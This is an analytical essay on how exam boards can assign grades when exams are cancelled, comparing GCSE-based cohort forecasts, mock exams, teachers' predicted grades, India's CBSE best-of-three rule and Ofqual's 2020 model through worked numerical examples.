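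Dong and Buchakjian-Tweedy (2026), in *Incremental Predictive Value of LLM Tutoring Interactions for Student Performance*, used 16,851 exchanges between students and an AI tutor on a university course to predict assignment scores. The average error was 3.02 points, compared with 3.14 when every student was predicted to get the median score, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But they had only 175 student records, and 91% of the scores were above 90, so there was little variation to predict.

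Mawdsley, Quilter and colleagues (2026), in *Archetypes or ability?*, analysed maths mocks taken by 119,034 UK students and predicted whether each student would pass a given question from their answers to the rest of the same paper. A model that used only the student's overall score was right 77% of the time, and adding which other questions the student had passed raised this to about 78%. In maths at least, the overall score seems to hold most of the useful information. All the answers came from one sitting, so the study doesn't show how students change between a mock and the summer.

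Chatbots have been tested less on this kind of prediction. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tested whether four open language models could predict from students' previous answers whether they would get their next question right. The best model was right 56% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have been right 51% of the time. These were older models without special training for the task, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

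Those systems may well do better, particularly if they have two years of a student's work instead of a list of grades. But GCSE grades don't show what a student learned afterwards, so a better model can't recover it from them. That is probably why the forest and the regression tied. If so, the most useful improvement would be a fuller record of each student's work.

### The case for forecasting whole cohorts

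Defenders of these forecasts can reply that the aim was always to predict results for whole groups of students, not individuals. For years, English exam boards have used GCSE results to help set A-level grade boundaries, which only requires knowing roughly how many students should get each grade.

Benton and Lin examined a method that divides students into ten groups by average GCSE grade and uses the share of the previous year's students in each group who got an A in the subject. If 60% of a group did, each new student in that group has a 60% chance of an A. For 100 such students, the exam board expects 60 As, and the true number will typically differ by only about five. But if the board has to give each student their most likely grade, it gives all 100 an A, and about 40 of those grades are wrong.

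Predictions based on earlier exam results are more accurate for qualifications with more entrants. Benton and Lin put the average standard error on the share getting an A at 0.74 percentage points for qualifications with more than 4,000 entrants at one board, and 5.33 points for those with 200 or fewer. Teachers' forecasts are also more accurate for groups than for individual students. FFT Education Datalab (2025) found that they closely matched GCSE results on average but were wrong for most students in all but four subjects.

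This is a good defence of using forecasts to check a national total, but even there they have limits. Standard errors measure only chance variation, so they don't account for any change since last year in the link between GCSEs and A levels. The forecast also depends on the comparison group. Students in Northern Ireland consistently did better at A level than others with similar GCSEs. For the Northern Irish board's qualifications, a forecast based on local results was right for 50.5% of grades, compared with 45.8% for one based on national results. Cambridge Assessment has warned of a similar problem at GCSE, where forecasts can make grades too harsh for courses with high-attaining students and too lenient for courses with weaker students.

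The apparent success of cohort forecasts is also partly circular. Benton and Lin point out that boards had used the forecasts when setting the 2010 grade boundaries, so the national results were bound to resemble them.

In an ordinary year, exam boards use the forecast to help decide how many students get an A, and the exam scripts to decide which ones. If 60 of those 100 students are due an A and there are no scripts, the board needs another way to choose the 60. It can't use their GCSE results, because the forecast puts all 100 in the same group.

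## What mock exams and teachers' forecasts show

GCSE results can't show what a student learned after 16, so an exam board without exams needs more recent evidence. Mock exams and teachers' forecasts can provide it, but both have faults that GCSE results don't have, mainly because schools produce them for other purposes. A mock has the advantage of being in the right subject, often uses a real past paper, and takes place only a few months before the exam. In principle, a teacher's forecast should be better still, because the teacher can combine the mock with everything else they have seen the student do.

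### How a mock differs from the exam

Schools usually hold mocks before they have finished teaching the course. They can leave out the remaining topics and test only part of the subject, or include them and let students lose marks on things nobody has taught them. Schools that use an old exam paper also have to decide what to do about its grade boundaries, which the exam board set for students who had finished the course and revised for it. A student who is exactly on track for a B in June will probably miss the B boundary in January.

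Students also have less reason to try in a mock. Revising for it takes time away from coursework and learning new material, so a sensible student might not revise. The mark therefore depends on how seriously the student took the mock as well as on what they knew. Some students will have an advantage because they have already practised on the same paper at home.

Teachers may also mark a mock harshly to frighten a complacent class into revising, or generously to keep a nervous one going. Both can be good teaching, but an exam board that receives a D from each of two schools can't tell which one was marked harshly as a warning.

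Most of these faults push mock marks down, so mocks probably understate what students can do by June. The shortfall presumably varies a lot between schools, and between students in the same class, so a board couldn't correct for it by adding the same number of marks to every score.

How much it varies is hard to establish. Schools in England set the mocks, mark them and keep the results, and researchers have no national record to compare with the final grades. They would also need a benchmark for the comparison, because even two real exams would often give a student different grades. Suppose that students learned and forgot nothing between the mock and the exam, that luck typically shifted each score by 6 marks, and that each grade was 10 marks wide. The two scores would then typically differ by 6 × √2, or about 8.5 marks. A student whose mock score was in the middle of a grade would get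 the same grade in the exam a little under half the time.

So a mock that matched half of all final grades would do about as well as a second exam. If the typical difference were 12 marks, after allowing for the average improvement, luck would account for half of the variance (8.5² is about 72, and 12² is 144). The rest would come from uneven learning, effort and marking. A board would want to know how large that share is before it put mock grades on certificates.

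### How accurate teachers' predictions are

There is far more evidence on predicted grades, because British universities use them to make offers and UCAS, the admissions service, keeps records of them. Wyness (2016), in *Predicted grades*, compared the predictions and results of 858,835 applicants from 2013 to 2015. Each applicant's best three A levels earned points, from 1 for an E to 6 for an A*, so AAA was worth 15. Teachers predicted the right total for 16% of applicants, too high a total for 75% and too low a total for 8.5%.

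Many of the errors were large:

| Result compared with prediction | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 6.0% |
| 4 points lower | 8.4% |
| 3 points lower | 15.9% |
| 2 points lower | 22.5% |
| 1 point lower | 22.7% |
| The same | 16.1% |
| 1 point higher | 6.5% |
| 2 or more points higher | 2.1% |

These figures imply that the average applicant fell about 1.7 points short. The gap was wider by 2019. Among 106,940 18-year-olds from England who applied that year, UCAS found an average shortfall of 2.45 points. Nearly 80% did worse than their teachers had predicted, and applicants predicted AAA typically got between ABB and BBB.

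Predictions for single subjects are right more often, because only one grade has to be correct. Wyness cites earlier research by Everett and Papageorgiou in which teachers predicted 51.7% of individual A-level grades correctly. Among applicants from England in 2019, however, only about 32% of predicted grades were correct, while 61% were too high and 7.5% too low.

One possible reason for the decline is that teachers lost some of their evidence. Most students used to take AS exams halfway through their A levels, so their teachers had recent marks from outside examiners. Reforms then separated the AS from the A level, and many students stopped taking it. Wyness warned in 2016 that this could make predictions harder and lead some schools to rely on GCSE results instead. The timing fits this explanation, but the studies covered different groups of applicants, and Everett and Papageorgiou's figures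 may reflect a grading scale that was easier to predict, since it had no A* until 2010. Teachers may also have become more generous.

Predictions were more accurate for strong students. Among applicants who got AAB or better, Wyness found that 32% of predictions were right, 46% too high and 21% too low. This is partly because nobody can predict more than A*A*A*, so predictions for top students have less room to be too high. Applicants who got EEE had an average prediction of CCD, which was five points too high. That gap partly comes from grouping students by their results, as with the A-level forecasts from GCSEs, so a board can't conclude that everyone predicted CCD should get EEE.

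### Why predictions are optimistic by design

It would be unfair to blame all of this on bad judgement by teachers. UCAS defines a predicted grade as the one the school believes an applicant is "likely to achieve in positive circumstances". This differs from the most likely grade, and the difference can be large.

A teacher can judge a student perfectly and still predict too high a grade. For example, a student might have a 25% chance of an A, a 50% chance of a B and a 25% chance of a C, depending on the questions and how the day goes. A B is most likely, but the teacher predicts an A because that is what the student would get in positive circumstances. That prediction will be too high three times out of four and never too low.

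The definition suits its purpose, because an applicant with a cautious prediction might never apply to a course they could have got into, while one with an optimistic prediction can keep a second offer in reserve. Wyness suggests that teachers use predictions partly as targets and have little incentive to predict low grades, which may discourage students and reduce their chance of an offer. An optimistic prediction may also make a student work harder, which would make the prediction slightly more accurate. None of these benefits remain when the prediction becomes the final grade, and students can't work towards a target for an exam that won't take place.

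Changing the definition helps less than one might hope. In 2020, England asked schools for the most likely grade and still got nearly twice as many A*s at A level as the year before. Schools knew by then that the grades would count, so a teacher who couldn't decide between a B and an A had good reason to choose the A. Even honest forecasts can inflate the results overall, because a teacher whose students each have a 60% chance of an A will forecast an A for all of them. If each student has a 40% chance instead, the teacher may forecast no As, which would deflate the results.

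### Whether a board can correct the optimism

The obvious remedy is to subtract the average error. If applicants usually fall about two points short, a board could take two points off every prediction. Wyness's figures make it possible to see roughly what would have happened to the applicants of 2013 to 2015:

| Correction | Too high | Right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
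| Subtract 1 point | 52.8% | 22.7% | 24.6% |
| Subtract 2 points | 30.3% | 22.5% | 47.2% |

Either correction would make the national results look much more normal, but under 23% of applicants would get the right total. Taking off two points would leave almost half with less than they went on to earn. Many of them would be only one point short, but that could still mean ABB when the university wanted AAB. Correcting the average error doesn't reduce the spread around it, which causes most of the damage to individuals.

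A more careful board would correct each prediction separately, using what it knows about the student and the school. The statistical model in UCAS's study took account of applicants' GCSE grades, predicted grades, A-level subjects, chosen degree, background and type of school, among other things, and allowed for differences between individual schools. Together, these factors explained 29% of the variation in the gap between predictions and results. If a board used this model to correct predictions, the remaining errors would typically be only about 16% smaller than if it had subtracted the same number of points from everyone.

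Differences between schools mattered less than newspaper complaints about generous schools suggest. Before adjusting for anything else, the researchers found that about 19% of the variation in the gap was between schools, and the rest was between students at the same school. A board that knew exactly how generous each school was, on average, could therefore reduce the typical error by about a tenth.

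UCAS built the model to compare groups of applicants, not to produce grades, so a model built for forecasting might do somewhat better. Some of the remaining variation also comes from luck in the exam, which no record could predict. But if the problem were mainly that some teachers are lenient and others strict, the model should have explained much more of the variation.

### India's best-of-three rule

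When India's CBSE cancelled its remaining Class 12 exams in the Gulf in spring 2026, students had already sat the papers held up to 28 February, and those marks stood. For the cancelled papers, the board issued a special scheme on 27 March. It did not ask teachers for forecasts. It used marks from tests that students had already taken at school, and Vishwakarma (2026), in *CBSE Issues New Result Policy For Class 12 Students*, sets out two rules:

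- In subjects where the written paper carries 70 or 80 of the 100 marks, schools submitted each student's marks from the quarterly test, the half-yearly exam and the final pre-board. The highest of the three counted.
- In subjects where the written paper carries 60, 50 or 30 marks, only the final pre-board counted. A student who had missed it got the mark from an earlier pre-board.

The first group includes history, biology and languages, according to the newspaper Deccan Herald, and the second includes marketing and artificial intelligence. The remaining marks, for practical work and internal assessment, stayed as schools had already recorded them. These rules were for regular students, and Mohanty (2026) reported in *CBSE announces new evaluation policy for Gulf students* that the board produced a separate policy for private candidates in June.

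Press accounts agree on the two rules but differ on students who had not sat exams. Pavithran, in *CBSE Class 12 evaluation in UAE, Middle East*, reported that students who had sat no exams would be graded entirely on school tests. Vishwakarma and Deccan Herald reported that the board would mark students absent if they had not sat any exam held up to 28 March. Both could be right if they meant different students, such as someone whose papers were all due in March and someone who had skipped a paper in February.

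The board's circular to school principals (CBSE, 2026) doesn't settle the matter, because it deals only with how to upload the marks and refers principals to the notification of 27 March for the rules. The circular, dated 7 April, gives 8 to 17 April as the period for uploading marks, whereas the newspapers had given 6 to 13 April. In it, the board also warns that it will not consider any later request to correct a wrong entry. This is a harsh condition for a certificate that may last a lifetime. If a school typed 46 instead of 64, the student would apparently have to keep the wrong mark or sit a new exam. Deccan Herald reported that students could ask for re-evaluation only in subjects where the board had held an exam.

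### The highest mark, the average or the latest

Take two invented students, Arjun and Meera, whose history exam the board has cancelled. NDTV's *CBSE Announces Alternate Assessment Scheme For Class 12 Students In West Asia* gives the split in history as 80 marks for theory and 20 for the rest. Arjun got 50 out of 80 in the quarterly test, 64 in the half-yearly exam and 60 in the pre-board. Meera got 50, 58 and 66. Both have 17 out of 20 for internal assessment. Their totals out of 100 depend on how the board combines the three tests:

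| Mark that counts | Arjun's total | Meera's total |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (the board's rule) | 81 | 83 |
| Average | 75 | 75 |
| Latest | 77 | 83 |

The average is the right choice if students' competence doesn't change during the year, so that their marks vary only by luck. Averaging cancels out much of that luck, as it does across subjects. But Meera seems to have been learning, so an average that includes her September marks probably understates what she knows in March.

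Counting only the latest mark assumes that older tests add nothing useful. This suits Meera and probably comes closest to measuring current competence, but it lets one bad morning decide the grade. It is odd that the board accepted this risk in marketing but not in history.

Counting the highest mark makes sense if low marks are mostly accidents. On that view, a student who once got 64 could presumably do it again, and the lower marks came from illness or not revising. This is partly right, because lack of effort can only lower a mark. The rule also never gives a student a lower mark than the other two rules would, which must have appealed to a board that was about to disappoint many families.

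However, luck pushes marks up as well as down, and the highest of three marks is usually a lucky one. Suppose three students know the same amount of history, with a true level of 60 all year, and luck shifts their marks according to a bell curve. If luck typically shifts a student's mark by 6, the highest of three tests will average about 65. For a more erratic student, whose marks typically shift by 9, it will average nearly 68, and for a very consistent one, whose marks typically shift by 3, it will average 62.5. A student who was ill for one test has only two chances to be lucky, so the typical student's bonus would fall from about 5 marks to 3.4.

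Students who improve also gain less from the rule. If a student's true level rises from 50 to 56 to 62 over the three tests, her highest mark will average about 63.4, only 1.4 above her level at the pre-board, because her earlier marks rarely exceed her last one. If she then reaches 66 by the day of the exam, the rule leaves her nearly 3 marks short, whereas it gives 5 marks too many to a student who learned nothing all year.

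A board could try to reward improvement by extending the trend in a student's marks. A straight line through Meera's three marks would give her 74 at the next step. But three marks are too few to tell steady progress from a lucky last result, and extending the line magnifies the effect of luck. Luck alone would typically cause an error of about 9 marks, one and a half times the error in a single test. The same method would give Arjun 68, higher than any mark he has had, even though he did worse in his last test than in the one before.

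The students who petitioned India's Supreme Court alleged that the formula had lowered their marks, Mittal (2026) reported in *CBSE Class XII*. A rule that picks the best of three assessments can still produce low grades if schools mark all three strictly and students do most of their revision after the last one. The board was unusually well placed to find out whether that happened in the Gulf.

Many of the affected students had sat real board papers in February, only weeks after their pre-boards. The board could have compared each school's two sets of marks in those subjects. If a school's students had scored 8 marks higher in the real papers than in the pre-boards, the board could reasonably have suspected that the school's other pre-boards were strict too. The comparison would have been imperfect, since a school's history teacher may be strict and its biology teacher lenient, but it would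 have involved the same students at the same school in the same year. None of the press accounts of the scheme mentions an adjustment of this kind.

Vishwakarma reported that the board admitted no alternative could fully match the accuracy of a full exam. The board charged no fee for the repeat exams it later agreed to hold, according to Free Press Journal's *CBSE To Conduct Class 12 Board Exams In 40 Subjects*.

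### Marks that students did not know would count

The board announced its scheme after the tests were over. Students who had treated the pre-board as practice found out in late March that it could decide their grade. This seems unfair even if the marking was perfect. A student who spent January learning the last chapters instead of revising the first ones made a reasonable choice under the rules at the time.

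A test that nobody expected to matter may still show what a student knows better than an exam taken after three weeks of cramming, since much of what was crammed will be forgotten by the autumn. It is also less prone to the problems that arise when people know a test counts. Students work harder for such a test, but they also hire tutors to drill them on likely questions, and some cheat. Teachers under pressure from parents may hint at what will come up or mark more generously.

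This works better for the students' side than for the teachers'. Students couldn't resit a pre-board, but schools uploaded the marks in April, when everybody knew what they were for. The board told schools to keep the answer sheets in case it wanted to check them, and threatened to cancel the results of schools that had acted unfairly. How well that worked would depend on how many answer sheets it checked. Even a thorough check would be better at catching invented marks than at correcting for a paper that was too easy.

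The reply also leaves out effort. Some students revise hard for every test, while others save their effort for the one that counts. The first group would have a lead in the pre-boards that might largely disappear by the real exam. A board could allow for a lack of revision if it lowered everybody's marks by a similar amount, but here the effect varies between students. Conscientious students may deserve credit for their effort, but the certificate is supposed to show how much history they know. Both groups were also competing for university places with students in India who had known all along which exam would count and had been able to revise for it.

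Students in the Gulf now have good reason to prepare for a pre-board as if it might end up replacing the final exam. That would make pre-boards better evidence if final exams were cancelled again, but teachers would find it harder to use them as a harmless warning.

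## Using a school's past results to grade its present students

A pre-board mark or a teacher's forecast may be badly wrong, but it is about the student who gets the grade, while a school's past results are about other students. When England's exam boards calculated A-level grades in August 2020, they relied most, for a typical class, on the grades of students who had taken the subject at the same school in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Many of those students had left before the class of 2020 started the course.

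If a quarter of a school's chemistry students have got an A every year, with the same teachers and a similar intake, a quarter is a sensible guess for this year too. But that only estimates the number of As, and doesn't help decide who should get them. Leila could also have revised for her mock, but she could do nothing about the grades of people who sat the exam when she was 15. Kelley's formula also uses a group average, but it combines that average with the student's own mark, and in 2020 there was no such mark.

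### How the English model worked

Ofqual called its method "direct centre-level performance". It assumed that a school would do as well in each subject as it had in recent years, unless this year's students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors. For A levels, that meant three years of the school's grades, adjusted for GCSE results. The central formula is:

P = c + r × (q − p)

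The exam boards applied it at every grade, each time counting the students who got that grade or a better one. Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 students taking the subject in 2020. For an A or better, the terms are:

- c is the share of the school's past students who got the grade or better. Here it is 17 out of 89, or 19.1%.
- p is the share of those past students who would have got it if they had done as well as students across the country with similar GCSEs. Here it is 18.8%.
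- q is the same expectation for this year's students, 22.5%.
- r is the share of students whose GCSE results the boards could find, taking the past or present figure, whichever is lower. Here it is 31 out of 35, or 0.89.
- P is the predicted share for this year, which is 19.1 + 0.89 × (22.5 − 18.8) = 22.4%.

The boards worked out p and q using the same ten GCSE groups as in their usual forecasts of national results. In Ofqual's example, 78.6% of the top group got an A or better, compared with 12.3% of the fourth group and 1.1% of the bottom one. If a school has more students from the top groups than it used to, q is higher than p and the prediction goes up.

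Ofqual's own calculation comes to 22.7%, because two of the inputs change slightly from one page to the next. With either figure, eight of the 35 students get an A or better.

The formula decides how many students get each grade, and the teachers' ranking decides which ones. In the example, the top eight got an A or A*, and the boards carried on down the list until every student had a grade. In a class of this size, the centre assessment grades had no effect beyond fixing the order. A teacher could put down a B for a student and see the model award a D, if enough classmates were ahead in the ranking. (Very small classes kept their teachers' grades.)

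The boards then checked the national totals. They gave each student a notional mark on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, spacing out students in the same class by rank. They then moved the national grade boundaries until the totals matched what students' GCSE results predicted for the whole country. Students closest to a boundary were therefore the first to move up or down a grade.

### A class of 25

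Take an invented class of 25 at a school where 12% of past students got an A and nobody got an A*. If this year's students have the same GCSE profile as their predecessors, 12% of 25 is three, so three As are available. Now suppose that their GCSEs are better, that the boards have GCSE results for everyone, and that the difference between q and p is 4 percentage points at each grade from A to D:

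| Grade or better | Past share | Students | Adjusted share | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 3 | 16% | 4 |
| B | 36% | 9 | 40% | 10 |
| C | 68% | 17 | 72% | 18 |
| D | 88% | 22 | 92% | 23 |
| E | 100% | 25 | 100% | 25 |

The adjustment raises the grades of four students, those ranked 4th, 10th, 18th and 23rd. They benefit from the whole class's GCSE results, so the student ranked fourth gets an A even if her own were the worst.

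The school could lose that A again if some students' GCSE results were missing. If the boards could find results for only 40% of the students, the adjustment would shrink to 1.6 points and the predicted share to 13.6%, or 3.4 students, which rounds down to three.

The national check could also change her grade. With four As in the class, Ofqual's formula for notional marks puts her 12.5 marks above the A boundary. If the boards then had to raise the boundary by 13 marks to reduce the number of As nationally, she would get a B.

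### An exceptional student at an ordinary school

Amara, another invented student, is at the top of this class. She is the best chemist the school has had in years, and her teacher is sure she would have got an A*. The school's past share of A*s is zero, so she can get one only if the adjustment is at least 2 percentage points. That is equivalent to half a student, which the boards would round up to one A*.

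Amara's own GCSEs help a little. In Ofqual's example figures, 36.1% of students in the top GCSE group got an A*, compared with 0.5% in the fifth group. If Amara is in the top group and takes the place of a fifth-group student in a class that otherwise resembles earlier ones, she adds 0.356 of an A* to the prediction. In a class of 25, that raises the predicted share of A*s by 1.4 percentage points, which is not enough to produce one. If a classmate with equally good GCSEs also replaced a fifth-group student, the increase would be 2.8 points, enough for one A*, which would go to Amara as the top-ranked student.

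So her A* depends less on her chemistry than on whether somebody else in the class also did very well at 16. The national check could still raise her to an A*, because she would be only about 4 notional marks below the boundary. But if her GCSEs were ordinary and she has improved greatly since, they add nothing, and she gets an A even though she is ranked first.

The same arithmetic works in reverse at the bottom of the list. If a school's past results imply one fail in a class of 25, the student the teacher ranks last has to fail, even if everyone in this year's class is competent.

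FFT Education Datalab published figures shared by one school. In one subject, 12.5% of past students had got an A*, and the adjustments cut this by 6.79 percentage points to 5.71%. For 27 students, that came to 1.54 A*s, and the school got one. The nearest whole number is two, so either the calculation rounded down or the national check removed the other. Nobody at the school had failed the subject in the previous three years, but the model predicted a fail rate of 2.3%. That came to 0.62 of a student, and one student got a U, the grade for a fail.

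### Why schools could not check the adjustment

Schools that tried to reproduce these adjustments often got very different answers. FFT Education Datalab traced part of the confusion to a change in GCSE grading. England was replacing grades A* to G with grades 9 to 1, a few subjects at a time, so students who took GCSEs in 2018 had more of the new grades than those in 2017. To compare the two years, the Department for Education counted an old A* as 8.5 and an old A as 7. These conversions were not quite equivalent to the new grades. As a result, many 2018 students likely to take A levels had average GCSE scores about 0.2 of a grade higher than 2017 students at the same position in the national ranking.

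A difference of 0.2 in the average GCSE score has a large effect near the top. FFT gave the deliberately implausible example of 20 students taking A-level maths, all with an average GCSE score of 8.1. According to the official table based on 2019 results, 48.4% of them should get an A*, or nearly ten students. If the average is 0.2 lower, the figure drops to 21.6%, or about four. A school could honestly believe that it had an outstanding year group when its students were no better than the previous year's.

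The official grades should have avoided most of this error. Ofqual's rules for the exam boards, *Requirements for the Calculation of Results in Summer 2020*, specify GCSE averages that Ofqual had normalised within each year, which compare students with others who took GCSEs at the same time. But FFT could find no published details of how Ofqual had done this, and schools did not receive the normalised scores. A head who suspected a mistake could not tell whether it was in the model or in the school's own spreadsheet.

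FFT also objected that the adjustment ignored how much progress a school's students usually made, and so would lower grades at schools that taught unusually well. This seems mostly mistaken. Both p and q assume average progress, but the formula uses only the difference between them, and a school's past results already reflect its good teaching. If the GCSE profile of its students hasn't changed, q equals p and the school's past results carry over unchanged, before the national check. The objection is stronger for a school whose teaching had recently improved, because the model averaged its better years with its worse ones.

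Ofqual considered giving credit for improvement but decided against it. An earlier analysis of GCSE results had found that only 0.8% of schools and colleges beat the national average change in both 2015 and 2016, so a trend in a school's results was rarely a good guide to the next year. That is a reasonable argument about schools in general, but it meant that students at the few schools that really were improving got no credit for it.

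### Testing the model on 2019

Ofqual tested the method on students who had taken exams in 2019, because there were no exam results the following year to compare with the model's grades. It used results from earlier years to predict these students' grades, then compared the predictions with the grades they had received. It tried 11 versions of the method on a few subjects. The one it chose was among the most accurate, and was easier to run in up to 157 qualifications at once than the more complex models, some of which failed to produce an answer.

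The results look good at first:

- In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. This leaves out schools with fewer than ten students in the subject.
- The same was true of 12 of the 22 GCSE subjects tested. Ofqual thought the GCSE figures slightly too low, because it had fewer years of results to work with than it would have in 2020.
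- In GCSE English language, English literature and maths, the prediction was within one grade for at least 99% of students.

Being within one grade is a loose standard. If a student would have got AAA and the model awards BBB, all three grades count as accurate. Ofqual also measured how often the model got the grade exactly right. It judged the range of these rates across subjects to be broadly similar to the range for how often ordinary marking gives the definitive grade. But the two rates can still differ widely within a subject. The model's exact accuracy was below 80% in every subject tested, whereas marking gives the definitive grade in a maths qualification up to 96% of the time.

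A more serious problem with the test is that Ofqual ranked students by their real exam marks, because teachers had not ranked them in 2019. This amounts to assuming that every teacher in England could predict exactly how their students would rank in the exam, including who would be lucky with the questions. The test therefore measured errors in how many of each grade a school received, but not errors in which students received them. Ofqual acknowledged this assumption in the body of its report, but the summary gives the accuracy figures without mentioning it.

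Suppose a huge sixth form has exactly the national spread of A-level grades in 2019, and the model predicts that spread perfectly. If the teachers' ranking matches the order of the exam marks, every student gets the right grade. But if the ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the exam marks, and both follow bell curves, only about 41% of students get the grade they would have got in the exam, even though the school has the right number of each grade.

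The figure of 0.8 is in the middle of the 0.76 to 0.85 range that Ofqual quotes from research on teachers' estimates. Rankings within a single school could be better or worse than that. In some of the mismatches, the teacher would have judged the student's competence correctly and the exam would have got it wrong. Even so, the published accuracy figures are best read as an upper limit, and the real accuracy could have been far lower.

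On results day, the model lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that schools had submitted. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of final grades were the same as the school's grade or within one grade of it. With about 718,000 entries, the remaining 3.6% is roughly 26,000 grades that moved by two or more. Many of the schools' grades were too generous, so a lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. But without an exam, nobody can tell how many of the cuts were corrections and how many were mistakes.

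### The International Baccalaureate's version

The International Baccalaureate faced the same problem that summer and gave more weight to students' own work. It used coursework and predicted grades, along with an adjustment based on the school's past record.

This would have been better for Amara. Her excellent coursework and predicted 7 would have counted directly towards her grade, even if nobody at her school had got a 7 before and she had no clever classmate.

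A student's grade would still have depended partly on how earlier students at her school had done. If the school's teachers had usually predicted one grade too high, the IB had reason to mark down this year's predictions, including those of a careful new teacher. If earlier students had done worse in exams than in coursework, the adjustment could count against a student who was excellent at exams. Both corrections make sense on average, but they apply a school's past pattern to individuals who may not fit it.

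The size of these effects is hard to judge because the IB described the inputs in words but did not publish a formula and worked example, as Ofqual did, so a school could not recalculate a grade to see what had gone into it. But a July grade could be lower than both the predicted grade and the coursework grade, so the adjustment could evidently outweigh both. The IB later raised many grades to match coursework, which gave more weight to the student's own record.

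### The case for stable totals

Ofqual had serious reasons for the English model, though it is easy to make it sound absurd, as many people did in August 2020. The education secretary had directed Ofqual in March to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. If Ofqual had accepted the schools' grades, the share of A-level entries with an A or better would have risen from 25.2% to 37.7%. In 2019 that share had changed by about one percentage point.

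Large increases like this also do harm, though it is less visible than the harm to a student given a U. Students who took A levels in 2019 and then applied for a job or a deferred university place would compete against people who got higher grades for work of the same standard. So would students in later years, if grades went back to normal. Universities would also find it harder to tell their strongest applicants apart.

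Generosity varied between schools too, which is probably the best argument for the model. Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard before they submitted their grades, and almost all the teachers it interviewed afterwards said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a "good day". Without the model, a school that followed the instructions strictly and submitted the most likely grades would have put its own students at a disadvantage. The model protected those students, because a school gained nothing from submitting generous grades for a large enough class.

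Ofqual considered simpler remedies, such as lowering every school's grades by the same amount, but students at the most generous schools would then have kept their advantage. It also considered predicting each student's grade from their own GCSEs, but judged the correlations, between 0.57 and 0.71 at A level, too weak, and thought that grading individuals purely on historical data might be "akin to profiling". Ranking, by contrast, relied on something teachers do fairly well, and a teacher who predicts every student one grade too high can still put them in the right order.

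Ofqual also built some leniency into the model. For example, it assumed that every student would have turned up for every exam, and it did not lower grades in large classes to offset the generous grades in small ones. The final share of A-level grades at A or better rose by about 2.4 percentage points, more than in a normal year. Ofqual had good reason to expect that schools' grades would be too high. In GCSE English in 2011, teachers' estimates for 332,300 students at one exam board would have given a C or better to about 40,000 more students than actually got one.

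All of this supports keeping the national totals under control, but it gives much less support to the grade on any one certificate. Suppose that each student at a school has a 12% chance of earning an A. Across thousands of such students, the share of As would be very close to 12%. In a class of 25 we would expect three As, but exactly three students would earn one only 24% of the time. In 35% of classes, four or more students would earn an A, and if the class were given only three, at least one of them would miss out even if the ranking were perfect. Good GCSE data would narrow this spread, but it couldn't remove it.

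In Ofqual's own tests, schools' actual GCSE English language results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model predicted. Ofqual took this as reassurance that the model would not widen gaps between groups of students. It also means that schools have good and bad years that the model doesn't pick up. Ofqual described the errors as unbiased, which may well be true across all schools, but an error in another school's favour doesn't help a student in an unusually good year group.

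The ranking cannot fix this, because it only determines which students get a fixed set of grades. If a teacher persuaded Ofqual that the student ranked fifth deserved one of the four As, another student would have to lose theirs. In an ordinary exam, all five could get an A if their scripts were good enough. Ofqual was right that teachers know more about their students than a formula can take into account, and it asked them for grades as well as a ranking. But in larger classes the model used only the ranking, so teachers there could not change the number of good grades.

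This matters most when a whole class gets better. If an excellent new teacher arrives in September 2018, everyone in Amara's class might learn a grade's worth more chemistry than earlier classes did. But they took their GCSEs before the improvement, the school's past results come from students this teacher never taught, and the class's ranking from 1 to 25 is the same as it would have been anyway. Because none of the model's inputs change, it gives every student the same grade as it would have without the new teacher.

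## Students who learn late or in bursts

Individual students can also improve in ways that a board's records miss. Many do much of their learning for an exam in the last few weeks before it. If a board can use only records up to March, it grades these students on evidence from before that learning took place.

Bursty preparation means studying in short, intense periods, often just before an exam, so competence rises late and fast. Researchers can measure it in online courses, where the software logs when each student works. *Relaxed Clustered Hawkes Process for Procrastination Modeling in MOOCs* (2021) measures how long a student puts off an assignment, as a share of the time from its release to the student's last work on it. A student who gets an assignment on 1 May, starts on 19 May and finishes on 21 May has a delay of 18 days out of 20, or 0.9. *Stimuli-Sensitive Hawkes Processes for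 Personalized Student Procrastination Modeling* (2021) sorted course activity into clusters. One had "bursty and intense" activity close to the deadline, while in another students finished about four days earlier.

Exam boards usually have only a few marks to go on, and the same low mark could come from four quite different students. Suppose that all four scored 50 in a January mock. In marks out of 100, they might know:

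| Student | In January | In June, if the exam goes ahead | In June, if the board cancels it in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves steadily | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Had a bad day in the mock | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| Knew the work but didn't try | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| Prepares in bursts | 50 | 68 | 52 |

The student who had a bad day could do much better without learning anything more, and another test a week later would probably correct the score. A second test wouldn't help an able student who makes no effort until a test counts, unless this one counted. Such students often learn in bursts too, since someone who doesn't try in a mock probably hasn't revised for it either. For a student who tries in the mock but learns in bursts, the 50 is correct, because this student doesn't know the material in January. The student will know it in June, but only if there is an exam to revise for.

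### Two students with the same marks

Several marks can rule out some of these explanations. One bad day can't account for three low marks in a row, for instance. But take three more invented students, Aisha, Ben and Chloe, who each sat three mocks before the board cancelled the exam:

| Student | Mocks | Mean | Highest | Latest plus 3 | Exam, if held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 60, 62, 64 | 62 | 64 | 67 | 67 |
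| Ben | 40, 42, 50 | 44 | 50 | 53 | 68 |
| Chloe | 40, 42, 50 | 44 | 50 | 53 | 53 |

Adding 3 to the latest mark, for the gain that students typically make by the summer, gives exactly the right mark for Aisha and Chloe. For Ben, the result is 15 marks too low, which means a D instead of a B on the ten-mark grades in Priya's example. His highest mark is 18 too low and his mean is 24 too low.

Any formula that uses only these marks has to give Ben and Chloe the same result, so a cleverer one wouldn't help. A result of 53 is right for Chloe but 15 too low for Ben. The best compromise, 60.5, is wrong by 7.5 for both. If one in five past students with this record did as well as Ben, and the rest did as well as Chloe, the best forecast on average would be 56. That is 12 too low for students like Ben and 3 too high for students like Chloe. Results from a million more students would make the one-in-five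 figure more precise, but the board still wouldn't know which students were like Ben.

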